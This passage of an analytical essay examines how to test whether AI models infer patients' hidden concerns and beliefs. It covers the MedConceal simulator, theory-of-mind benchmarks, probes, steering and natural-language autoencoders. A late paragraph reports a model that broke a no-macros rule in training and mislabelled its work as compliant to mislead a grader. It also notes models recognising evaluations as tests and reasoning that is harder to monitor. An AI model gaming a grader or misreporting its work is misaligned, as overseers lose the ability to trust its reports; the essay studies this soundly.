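Suppose a is 0.7 and p is 0.8 on every turn. Each turn keeps 70% of the old evidence and adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the evidence reaches 0.24, 0.41, 0.53 and then 0.61, crossing a threshold of 0.6 on the fourth turn. After n such turns the evidence is p(1 − a<sup>n</sup>), which never exceeds p. If the doctor's turns all had a p of 0.5, the evidence would never reach 0.6.

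MedConceal's own settings, *a* = 0.65 and a threshold of 0.20, are easier to meet. Assuming 0.20 is the higher of the two thresholds, a single turn with *p* = 0.58 is enough, because 0.35 × 0.58 ≈ 0.20.

The formula depends on what this patient is hiding only through the word overlap and an adjustment for the type of concern. A doctor can score well on most of the ten features with sentences that would suit any patient, such as "That sounds hard. What worries you most?" This is fairly realistic, since a kind, open question often gets people talking, but it means that surface conformity can bring out a hidden concern. The share of concerns disclosed measures how well the doctor draws patients out, which a doctor can do without any idea of what is troubling them until they say it.

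The rule stops a doctor who knows the four categories from making progress by asking about misconceptions, fears, communication barriers and money one by one. If GPT-5-mini classes a turn as this kind of questioning, the evidence does not change on that turn. Most of the doctors rarely tried it, but it made up 41.7% of Qwen's turns in the eight-turn intervention task. The rule could also penalise good practice, because a real doctor should sometimes ask outright whether a patient can afford a treatment. Its fairness depends on how well GPT-5-mini distinguishes a natural question about money from one asked only to work through the categories.

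### What the doctors found

The table shows the confirmation results when the models were limited to eight turns. The category and specific scores are F1 scores, so wrong answers and missed concerns both lower them.

| Doctor | Concerns disclosed | Specific concerns named | Category score | Specific score | Cases with a correct answer but no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 55.8% | 41.1% | 0.574 | 0.523 | 22.7% |
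| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 51.3% | 0.619 | 0.503 | 27.0% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 52.0% | 8.1% | 0.201 | 0.143 | 0.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.1% | 11.1% | 0.225 | 0.193 | 5.7% |
| Doctor-R1 | 34.8% | 45.1% | 0.670 | 0.489 | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 41.1% | 0.554 | 0.485 | 54.0% |

Clinicians drew out the most concerns, but their lead over Claude is small enough to be due to chance. The lead depends on which clinicians took part, since those whose first language was English drew out 68.8% of the concerns and the others drew out 50.4%, slightly less than Claude. The comparison also slightly favours the clinicians, because they could continue past eight turns if they had time left.

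It is easier to identify the category of a concern than the specific concern. If a doctor wrote that the bus driver could not afford her tests, the category would be right, because disruption to work also counts as a financial concern, but the doctor would have misunderstood her. The specific score is therefore much more relevant to a test of human modelling. The two scores also rank Doctor-R1 and the clinicians differently. Doctor-R1 scored higher than the clinicians on categories, 0.670 to 0.574, but lower on specific concerns, 0.489 to 0.523. (The paper's text gives OpenBioLLM the best eight-turn category score, 0.688, but its table shows that this figure comes from the longer runs.)

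The clinicians also listed fewer hidden concerns than they could have. When Claude read their conversations and listed the concerns instead, it named 64.6% of the specific concerns, compared with the clinicians' 41.1%. More of Claude's answers were wrong, but the specific score still rose from 0.523 to 0.567. Part of the difference between clinicians and models therefore comes from how readily they write down a concern they suspect.

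### Inference about the patient or a good guess

GPT-5.2 named 41.1% of the specific concerns, the same share as the clinicians, although patients had disclosed less than half as many concerns to it. At least two-fifths of the concerns it named correctly must have been ones the simulator still counted as hidden. In 54.0% of its cases, the patient had disclosed no concerns and GPT-5.2 still named at least one correctly.

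Han and colleagues attribute this to inference after the conversation, with little support from what the patient said. But the inference could still be specific to the patient. If the bus driver answers every question about her heart but changes the subject when asked about work, a perceptive doctor might conclude that work is the problem. Alternatively, GPT-5.2 may have relied on base rates, meaning how common each worry is among similar patients. Many people who refuse a colonoscopy are afraid of the procedure, so a model that attributed this fear to all of them would often be right without drawing on anything specific to each patient.

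Stereotypes can also help people guess what someone is thinking. Psychologists test this by filming someone, asking that person afterwards what they were thinking at certain moments, and having strangers guess. *Reading Between the Minds* (Lewis, Hodges and colleagues, 2012) found that guesses about new mothers were more accurate when they fitted the stereotype of new mothers, particularly if the mother's actual thought fitted it too. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) found that more stereotypical guesses were also more accurate when American students guessed the thoughts of Middle Eastern men, although they had expected stereotypes to mislead the students. Guesses that stayed closer to what the man was saying at the time were more accurate too.

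Researchers who study first impressions separate two kinds of accuracy. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* describes distinctive accuracy as matching what is unique to a person, and normative accuracy as matching what is true of the average person. MedConceal's specific score combines both kinds of accuracy.

A control could show whether the model is responding to the individual patient or guessing from base rates. A researcher would write pairs of patients with the same chart but different hidden concerns, such as one bus driver who fears for her job and another who fears dying as her father did. After each conversation, the researcher would mark the model's answers against the patient's own concerns and then against the other patient's. If GPT-5.2 named 41% of the patient's own concerns and 38% of the other patient's, nearly all its success would come from base rates, whereas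 41% and 5% would mean it was responding to the individual. A simpler check would be to give the model only the chart and count how many concerns it could name. Han and colleagues report neither test.

Hodges and Kezer rated every guess for how stereotypical it was and how closely it matched the person's own words. Rating the concerns that doctors submit in MedConceal the same way would also help.

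The 54.0% is also hard to interpret. The judge model that compared answers with hidden concerns had instructions to accept a match only if the patient had explicitly said something to support it. If the judge followed them, GPT-5.2's patients had said something relevant in those cases and the simulator's tracker had missed it. If it did not, it gave credit for guesses. The clinicians' 22.7% is ambiguous in the same way. The measure also counts only cases in which the patient disclosed nothing, so it cannot detect guessing once the patient has disclosed even one concern.

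A model's guesses may become more confident as a conversation goes on. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to explain ambiguous social incidents. The models' explanations grew more certain without any new evidence.

### Sounding empathetic and dealing with the concern

In the intervention task, the patient must first disclose the main concern. After that, several of the doctor's turns in a row must score well on a second formula based on the same ten features. The simulator also requires a minimum number of turns between the disclosure and success. A separate judge model rates the doctor's empathy from 0 to 2.

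| Doctor | Empathy, eight turns | Success, eight turns | Success, up to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (average 8.2 turns) | 1.44 | 42.7% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.90 | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| Doctor-R1 | 1.94 | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.95 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 1.54 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 1.88 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The clinicians had the highest success rate but the lowest empathy rating, while GPT-5.2 was rated highest for empathy and succeeded in one case in 13. GPT-5.2 also led the eight-turn models on explaining its reasons, solving problems and giving practical advice. A hospital choosing a system by these style ratings would have picked one of the worst at the task. Some of the style figures may contain copying errors, since three models have identical readability and words per turn in both tasks, to three decimal places. But the gap in empathy ratings between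 clinicians and most of the models is large in both tasks.

With up to 20 turns, Doctor-R1, whose developers trained it to question patients, matched the clinicians' 42.7%. The two succeeded on different cases.

| Who succeeded | Cases | Probing turns, clinicians | Probing turns, Doctor-R1 | Reassurance or plan, clinicians | Reassurance or plan, Doctor-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63 | 16.8% | 10.7% | 32.1% | 61.4% |
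| Clinician only | 65 | 19.2% | 0.8% | 33.2% | 89.4% |
| Doctor-R1 only | 65 | 6.0% | 12.6% | 42.9% | 60.2% |
| Neither | 107 | 5.7% | 1.3% | 55.3% | 89.8% |

If their successes had been unrelated, both would have succeeded in about 55 cases, so the observed 63 is only slightly more than expected by chance. The kappa between their outcomes is about 0.11. Some of the disagreement is probably luck, because each had only one conversation per case. Running Doctor-R1 twice on the same patients would show how often its own outcomes match.

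GPT-5-mini rated 75.9% of all of Doctor-R1's intervention turns as moderately or strongly empathic, compared with 23.4% of the clinicians'. But in cases where only the clinician succeeded, Doctor-R1 probed for concerns in 0.8% of its turns and reassured the patient or gave instructions in 89.4%. The clinicians probed in 19.2% of theirs. Doctor-R1's conversations in these cases were longer (19.3 turns, compared with 7.9), which lowers its probing percentage, but the clinicians still asked about ten times as many probing questions per conversation (about 1.5, compared with about 0.15).

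One of these patients had a knee injury and lived on a remote island. The clinician found out that cost and travel were obstacles and suggested a remote consultation. Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopaedic assessment from the start, and the conversation never revealed why the patient could not get to one. Its advice might have suited most people with the same injury. Surface conformity could explain this pattern, but the model may also have been able to identify the obstacles and simply did not check for them.

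Models can also detect a problem without responding to it adequately. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians read ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed a patient's false assumption. In three, the correction took up 5% of the reply or less, and most of the rest answered the question the patient should not have been asking.

The link between probing and success is partly built into MedConceal. GPT-5-mini labels which turns are probes. It also scores the same turns, including for inviting worries, and these scores determine whether the patient discloses anything. Doctors who probe are therefore bound to do better with this simulated patient, which does not show whether they would do better with a real one.

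The success rate also adds little information beyond the disclosure rate. In the longer runs, patients disclosed the main concern to Doctor-R1 in 43.7% of cases, and Doctor-R1 succeeded in 42.7%. For Claude, the figures were 33.7% and 33.3%. On average, the models succeeded almost exactly three turns after disclosure, which looks like the shortest delay the simulator allows. Nearly any continuation after disclosure seems to have been enough for success, so the test does little to distinguish a doctor who addresses the patient's worry from one who only continues the conversation politely.

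### How easily the patient opens up

The longer confirmation runs cast more doubt on the disclosure rule. OpenBioLLM, with 8 billion parameters, drew out 94.4% of the hidden concerns when it had up to 20 turns, far more than the clinicians did. The extra turns explain much of this. In eight turns it had drawn out 52.0%, which works out to a chance of about 8.8% per turn for each concern still hidden, if that chance is constant. At that rate, 20 turns would draw out about 84% (1 − 0.912<sup>20</sup>) even if the questions got no better.

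Persistence can be good in a doctor, but a real patient who keeps hearing similar questions may get annoyed and say less. In MedConceal's formula, a weak turn lowers the evidence for a concern that is still hidden, but a concern stays revealed once it has been revealed.

OpenBioLLM, again with up to 20 turns, drew out the main concern in only 4.0% of intervention cases. The clinicians' rates were similar across the two tasks, at 55.8% and 48.7%. In intervention, the doctor has a plan to promote, and OpenBioLLM may have filled its turns with arguments for it. That would be a real weakness, but the model's results differ so much between tasks that neither of its rates is a general measure of its ability to draw patients out.

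Qwen's results are even stranger. In the longer runs, patients disclosed 93.4% of their concerns to it, but it named only 6.4% of them afterwards. Qwen may have asked good questions but missed most of the concerns in the answers. Or the tracker may have counted concerns that the patient never clearly stated. Qwen's written lists may also have gone wrong for some unrelated reason, and one of Han and colleagues' own checks suggests this. When they raised the disclosure threshold, patients disclosed fewer concerns to Qwen in eight turns (25.0%, down from 43.1%), but its category score rose from 0.225 to 0.536.

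To audit the tracker, Han and colleagues had one annotator judge 160 turns from the clinicians' conversations without seeing GPT-5-mini's labels. Kappa between the annotator and the tracker was 0.73 for whether the patient had disclosed a concern and 0.78 for whether the doctor had dealt with it. The annotator also read 24 whole conversations and chose the same turn as the tracker for the first disclosure in 20 of them.

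These are good results, but the audit included none of the models' conversations, where the strange figures arose. Small errors also accumulate over long conversations. If the tracker wrongly counted a given concern as disclosed on 5% of turns, it would make that mistake at least once in 64% of 20-turn conversations.

Han and colleagues then changed the simulator's settings one at a time and reran the eight-turn conversations for Doctor-R1 and Qwen.

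| Setting changed | Doctor-R1, success in intervention | Qwen, success in intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| Disclosure threshold raised from 0.20 to 0.25 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Threshold for dealing with the concern lowered from 0.30 to 0.25 | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Less weight on earlier turns when judging the response | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| No adjustment for the type of concern | 1.3% | 1.7% |
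| Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the turns instead of GPT-5-mini | 10.3% | 7.7% |

Doctor-R1 stayed ahead in all but one of these variants, and in every variant of the confirmation task. The ranking of these two models is therefore fairly stable, but the percentages are not. Making the simulated patient only slightly more guarded cuts Doctor-R1's success rate to less than a sixth. Nobody has measured how guarded real patients are on this scale, so the 15.0% can't be interpreted outside the simulator.

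In the row with the lower threshold, Doctor-R1's score halved, although making success easier should have raised it. The drop is about three times its standard error. Something else may have differed between the runs, and if so, the other rows may not isolate the effect of their settings either.

### From forum posts to real patients

Patients wrote about the hidden concerns on the forum, and Han and colleagues rebuilt the cases as though the patients had kept them back. Nobody asked the original posters whether they would have withheld them in a clinic, so Han and colleagues say that the labels are "not ground-truth mental states". They reasonably argue that people may tell an anonymous forum what they would not tell their own doctor. But the posters chose to write, mostly in English, and could describe their situation well. Patients who can't do that may have different concerns and hide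 them differently.

The clinicians knew their patient was a computer program, which may have made them blunter or less curious. They were also young, with an average age of 31, and 65% had one to five years' experience. More experienced clinicians did about as well as the others, succeeding in 45.1% of intervention cases compared with 41.7%. Medical educators usually want examination scores to rise with training, so this is mildly discouraging, although doctors may not get better at finding hidden concerns as they get older. Native English speakers scored higher on drawing out concerns, which could reflect real skill in conversation, or could be irrelevant variance if GPT-5-mini gives higher scores to idiomatic English.

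Each intervention case also has only one acceptable plan. If a doctor learns that a patient can't afford the emergency department and they agree on a cheaper urgent care clinic, the doctor may fail the case, even though a doctor who understood the patient might respond this way.

The study had no patient actors for comparison, and Han and colleagues recommend adding them as a next step. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* describes a similar study of human doctors, in which actors made 400 clinic visits, posing as patients with personal circumstances for the doctor to discover. Internists who overlooked clues to those circumstances were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit. An actor could just as easily pose as a patient in a chat with an AI system, and the system would have no reason to treat the conversation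 as a test.

Real visits can be scored in nearly the same way. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes how the US Department of Veterans Affairs began using recordings of patients' appointments in 2013 to give doctors feedback. Reviewers noted how often doctors asked about clues that something in a patient's life was affecting their care, and how often the treatment plan took account of what the doctors found. These two measures correspond closely to confirmation and intervention in MedConceal. If AI systems ranked in the same order on MedConceal and on recordings like these, we would have much better reason to believe that MedConceal's simulated patients open up for the right reasons.

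## Tests that change the patient's beliefs or examine the model's internal state

MedConceal, which tests whether a model can find concerns the patient does not volunteer, can credit a model for guessing what most patients with the same chart worry about. Pairing patients who share a chart but not a concern, like the two bus drivers, makes such guesses nearly useless. In a full paired test, the two versions of the patient also have the same symptoms and way of talking, and differ only in what they believe or fear. Once the model has had a chance to learn what the patient believes or fears, its questions, predictions and advice should differ between the two versions.

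### One patient with two reasons for refusing a statin

For example, the simulated patient could be a 61-year-old woman whose doctor has recommended a statin. Two versions of her open the chat with the same message: "I've decided not to take it." If the model asks why, one version answers, "My brother could hardly climb the stairs when he was on those." The other answers, "I already can't collect everything I'm prescribed."

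The model's first question should be the same for both, because it has seen identical text. Asking why she decided against the tablets is a good way to learn her reasons, but only what the model says after she answers can be evidence of human modelling.

| | She fears her brother's side effects | She can't afford the tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Next question | What happened to her brother, and whether it stopped when he came off the tablets | Which prescriptions she leaves uncollected, and what she pays |
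| Prediction if the tablets become free | She still refuses | She probably starts them |
| Prediction if she starts them and her legs ache after gardening | She blames the tablets and stops | She probably carries on |
| Advice | How likely muscle pain is for her, and what to do if it happens | The cheapest suitable version, help with charges, a review of her other prescriptions |

The predictions are harder than the advice to get right by repeating the patient's words. She never mentions free tablets or gardening, so the model has to infer what someone with that belief would do.

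A stock reply fits both versions of the patient: "Many people feel unsure about statins. Serious side effects are rare, and there are low-cost versions. Shall we go through your options?" An ordinary rubric might give this reply a point for addressing side effects in one conversation and for addressing cost in the other. To prevent that, the tester also has to count how often the model raises the other patient's reason, as with the bus drivers.

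The tester should also score predictions by pair, counting a pair as correct only if the model is right about both patients. A model that always predicts that free tablets will solve the problem is right for half the patients, but never for both members of a pair. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time.

A model could still pass if it has learned to follow any mention of a relative's trouble with a paragraph about muscle pain. To check for this, the tester can add a version in which the patient says, "My brother could hardly climb the stairs when he was on those, but that turned out to be his hip." A model that still reassures her about muscle pain is responding to the mention of her brother's trouble rather than to what she believes.

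The patient simulator can bias the comparison too. If told that the patient is short of money, it may also write shorter or less educated-sounding messages, and the doctor model may react to that style. Scripting the patient's first few answers would avoid this.

### Predicting from the belief or from the facts

A more demanding pair of cases separates what the patient believes from what is true. In both, the record shows that her insurance covers the statin in full. In the first she knows this, and in the second she thinks it would cost her $200 a month. A model that uses only the record will predict that she collects the tablets in both cases, while a model that accounts for her belief will predict that in the second she leaves them at the pharmacy until somebody tells her they are covered.

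Developmental psychologists have used this idea since the 1980s. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child who predicts that Sally will look in the box is going by where the marble actually is. If the child says the basket, they have either allowed for Sally's false belief or learned that people look for things where they left them.

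Michal Kosinski concluded from early results that language models could solve theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed Kosinski's examples slightly, without changing the principle, and the model failed. For example, some stories involve a person who is misled by a container's label because they can't see what is inside. Ullman made the container transparent, so the person should no longer be misled.

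In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story one step at a time to find out why models got it wrong. The models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. A model with that gap in common sense might still track beliefs well when a story states what everyone has noticed. Similarly, a model that makes the wrong prediction in the statin pair may have failed to use the woman's belief, or it may lack information about how prescription charges work. The tester can find out by asking it about charges separately.

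These results are outdated as a measure of what models can do, but they remain useful for designing tests because they show that a high score on a familiar story can disappear when one detail changes.

### Stating a belief and using it

A model can correctly say what someone believes and then reason as if that person knew the truth. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A later version of the paper also tests GPT-5.

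| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Nearly all the models recognised that Mary doesn't know about the mould. But GPT-4o did no better than chance at predicting what people would do, and it correctly judged whether their conduct was reasonable only 15.3% of the time. A score that far below chance points to a consistent mistake. GPT-4o seems to have judged people by the facts in the story rather than by what they knew. Some of the gap may come from the word "reasonable", which a model could take to mean "turned out well", but that would not explain the errors in predicting what people do. GPT-5 did worse on both questions than the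 older o1-preview, so newer models had not steadily improved.

Asking the models to think step by step helped only somewhat. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox but cannot know that it contains a venomous snake. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control.

Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knew worked much better. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o still judged only 42.2% of cases correctly. At least some models could therefore use a belief when the prompt drew attention to it, but often did not consider it otherwise. This suggests testing a simple change to medical systems, in which the model writes down what the patient believes before it drafts each reply. AMIE's published design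 does not include this step.

In the stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they identified what people knew. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more alert when health is involved. If so, a model might do well on clinical pairs partly because they concern health. A tester should therefore include some pairs in which the patient's belief is not medically alarming, such as a mistaken belief about the pharmacy's opening hours.

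Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed names for the two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They measured the functional kind by regret, the reward lost over T rounds compared with the best possible response to this particular partner:

regret = Σ (reward from the best response − reward actually obtained)

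In one test, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Someone who chose at random would average 1 point per round less than the best play. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move 96.8% of the time but still averaged 0.97 points per round less than the best play. If it had played the move that beat its own prediction, the gap would have been about 0.05 points.

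A small program that kept a table of past moves and their results easily beat all the language models, losing only 0.08 points per round. Nobody would say the program understood its opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and argue that what matters in practice is whether a system adapts, not whether it has an explicit model of another mind. Adaptation may be enough for a hospital but not for a safety auditor, because a system might learn from thousands of consultations which replies get patients to accept statins without understanding the patients, much as the program learned which moves win.

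### A persuasion game with hidden and revealed beliefs

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game that comes closer to a consultation. A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development, which the target may like, dislike or be indifferent to. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader wins by revealing two particular effects, but loses by revealing all four, because the target then chooses a different proposal.

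The target is a simple program that always chooses the best proposal given its values and the information it has. It answers questions about its information and values but never offers any unprompted, and emotional appeals have no effect on it. The persuader can see the target's information and values in the revealed condition but has to ask about them in the hidden condition.

The 124 people who played against this program won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but did not clearly beat chance in hidden ones. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested a later model, o3, which won 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones. A persuader who disclosed six facts at random would win about 7.5% of the time.

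o3's play resembles the stock reply about statins. In hidden games, it disclosed an average of 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while people disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. o3 could combine a person's knowledge and values into a plan when it was given them, but it did not find them out first.

The low score does not prove that o3 lacked theory of mind. People have theory of mind, yet they failed 71% of hidden games, and some never won. Moore and colleagues list weak planning, poor memory and an unusually unhelpful partner as other possible causes.

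When people replaced the program in the target's role, o3 won 51% of hidden games and human persuaders won 34%. With only about 44 games on each side, the difference was not statistically clear, but o3 was obviously no longer at chance. Unlike the program, real people volunteer information and respond to rhetoric. In a further experiment, people acted on their own values, and o3 again outperformed human persuaders. A chatbot that gets real patients to accept a statin may therefore have done so without working out why they had refused.

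A statin test could use the same two conditions. In the revealed condition, the tester would include the woman's reason for refusing in the model's instructions, and in the hidden condition the model would have to ask for it. If the advice differs between the pair only in the revealed condition, the model can use her reason when given it but does not find it out on its own.

### How newer models do

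Results for models from the second half of 2025 onwards are mixed. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to produce particular beliefs in characters by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, a model could make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by letting her see it there, sending her out and then moving it. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat people. Its success varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, than people's did. The comparison with people is approximate because the human scores came from 40 people who used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two easy tasks.

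Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on the false-belief questions than on the tasks themselves, but GPT-5 did about equally well on both. GPT-5's result seems at odds with its results on SimpleToM, probably because Slater and colleagues told the models which beliefs to produce, whereas the question about Mary is what she will do, with no mention of her beliefs. A patient refusing a statin is more like Mary, since nobody tells the doctor to think about what the patient believes.

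*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that act in a simulated physical setting, gives separate scores for literal and functional theory of mind. On its hard cooperative tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 45.5% on the literal questions but only 3.0% on the functional tasks. Some of that gap may come from difficulty carrying out the tasks for reasons unrelated to beliefs, rather than from a failure of theory of mind. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro scored higher on the functional measure (39.2%) than on the literal one (27.5%), so neither score can be used as a substitute for the other.

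*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models' actions do not reliably match their predictions about others. But the models in these experiments are behind the current ones. Results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on the same tests do not appear to be public and might be much better. None of the experiments used patients, so a developer who wants to know how a current model handles the statin pair would have to test it on that pair.

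### Reading what a model represents about its user

Someone with access to a model's internals can look for the belief itself. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. For the statin patient, a researcher would write conversations with many patients whose reasons for refusing are already settled, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

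p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

comes out close to 1 for patients who fear side effects and close to 0 for patients who can't afford the tablets. The researcher would then try the probe on patients it was not trained on.

Chen and colleagues used this kind of reading in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Their dashboard sits beside a chatbot and shows, with updates as the conversation goes on, how the chatbot represents the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0% to 100%. Users can also change the representation. If a user pins the gender as male, the system sets that confidence to 100% and the chatbot rewrites its answer to match.

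A model may use a patient's age and education to guess at her beliefs. A chatbot that represents the woman as poor might offer her a cheaper statin when she is worried about her legs. A good set of pairs would therefore include well-off patients who refuse because of cost and poor patients who refuse because of side effects.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026) covers more than demographics. The researchers question a model about its user after an ordinary conversation, compress the answers into a short list of numbers, and train the system to recover the same answers from those numbers alone. When they changed the numbers to alter what the model had inferred about the user's intentions, its tendency to refuse the same request changed.

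The "beliefs" in that title are the model's beliefs about the user, not the user's own. They could include "this user is afraid of muscle pain", the kind of belief needed to test human modelling, but the findings about refusals concern beliefs about the user's intent. A study of patients would have to start with questions about what they fear and what they think is true.

Emotions are similarly difficult to probe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied how language models represent emotion concepts, to explain why the models sometimes act as though they have emotions. A representation of fear may relate to the topic, the character the model is playing or the patient. For example, a probe for fear might give a high reading when the bus driver mentions her father's heart attack, although she is actually afraid of losing her job. To tell these apart, researchers would need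 some patients who describe alarming things calmly and others who are frightened by something harmless.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Even if the statin probe classifies 95% of new patients correctly, it may only have learned to detect words. When a patient types "can't collect everything I'm prescribed", the model's activations carry information about that phrase. A researcher can check for this by training the same sort of classifier on the words of the messages alone. If it is also right 95% of the time, using the activations has not improved accuracy.

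Even if the activations contain information that the words do not, the model may not use it. A language model learns to predict text, and a patient's fear helps predict what she will write next. The model may therefore infer her fear to make that prediction and still give everyone the same advice. Similarly, in rock, paper, scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's next move almost perfectly but did not act on the prediction.

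An intervention tests for use by changing the representation while leaving the conversation alone. A common way to do this is to average the activations for the patients who fear side effects, subtract the average for the patients who can't afford the tablets, and call the result v. The researcher then takes a conversation with a patient who can't afford them and replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αv

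where α sets the strength of the change. If the model now asks about muscle pain, although the woman has typed only about money, something in that direction influences its replies.

The researcher can also remove the information. If v has a length of 1, then

h′ = h − (h·v)v

deletes whatever part of the activations lies along v. If the model's advice to the two patients differed before and no longer does, the difference depended on that part of the representation.

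Both methods can give misleading results. Adding v may only make the words "muscle pain" more likely, without changing anything that could be called a belief. A better test measures a response that the change does not name. For example, after switching the representation from cost to side effects, the researcher could ask whether the woman would start the tablets if they became free. If the model uses the representation as a belief about her, its answer should change from yes to no.

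Interventions can also change behaviour unrelated to their target. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, mentions a study in which pushing a model towards joy made it less careful about privacy, and pushing it towards anger made its language more toxic. Researchers should therefore compare the intervention with a random one of the same size, and check that the model still gives the right dose and recognises an emergency.

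### Translating internal activity into text

Probes detect only what they were trained to detect, so they will miss "her brother could hardly climb the stairs" unless someone trained one for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that produces free text instead. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

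The descriptions can reveal how a model represents its user, including the user's gender or occupation. In one case, a model acted on a mistaken representation of its user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Well before it wrote any Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

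Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and converted them back into activations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number but learned from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by making those words more likely. The free-tablets question would rule out the same explanation for the statin patient.

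The descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, the method might name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. "The patient is worried about money" might therefore be fairly reliable if it keeps appearing, but "the patient stopped collecting her inhaler in March" would need checking against the conversation.

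The method can also detect when a model represents its situation as a test, even when its output doesn't mention it. Opus 4.6 showed signs of this more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the evaluations more realistic. In training, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros (short programs that automate steps) and labelled its work as if it had complied. The method's descriptions referred to a presumed grader and treated the label as a way to mislead it. A doctor model talking to a simulated patient might also represent the grader more fully than the patient, and the transcript alone would not show this.

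Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to work that can improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now work well enough that Anthropic uses them as the basis for some of its monitors on live systems, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

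Another problem for a test of human modelling is that the program writing the descriptions is also a language model. It might read traces of "my brother" and "the stairs" in the activations and infer a fear of side effects that the doctor model never inferred. The version of the patient whose brother had a bad hip would help check for this. If the descriptions report a fear of side effects for her too, the program is probably adding it, unless the doctor model also treats her as afraid. An intervention could then settle whether the doctor model's advice depends on the inferred fear.

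## What high and low scores say about whether a model represents people

The table compares the eight cases using Kane's chain of inferences, which runs from the conversation to a decision or a claim.

| Case | Who plays the patient | Who marks | Link tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations of doctors | Patient actors | Examiners, sometimes the actors | Scoring and generalization; extrapolation in the Canadian study | Low communication scores predicted complaints years later, for reasons that remain unclear |
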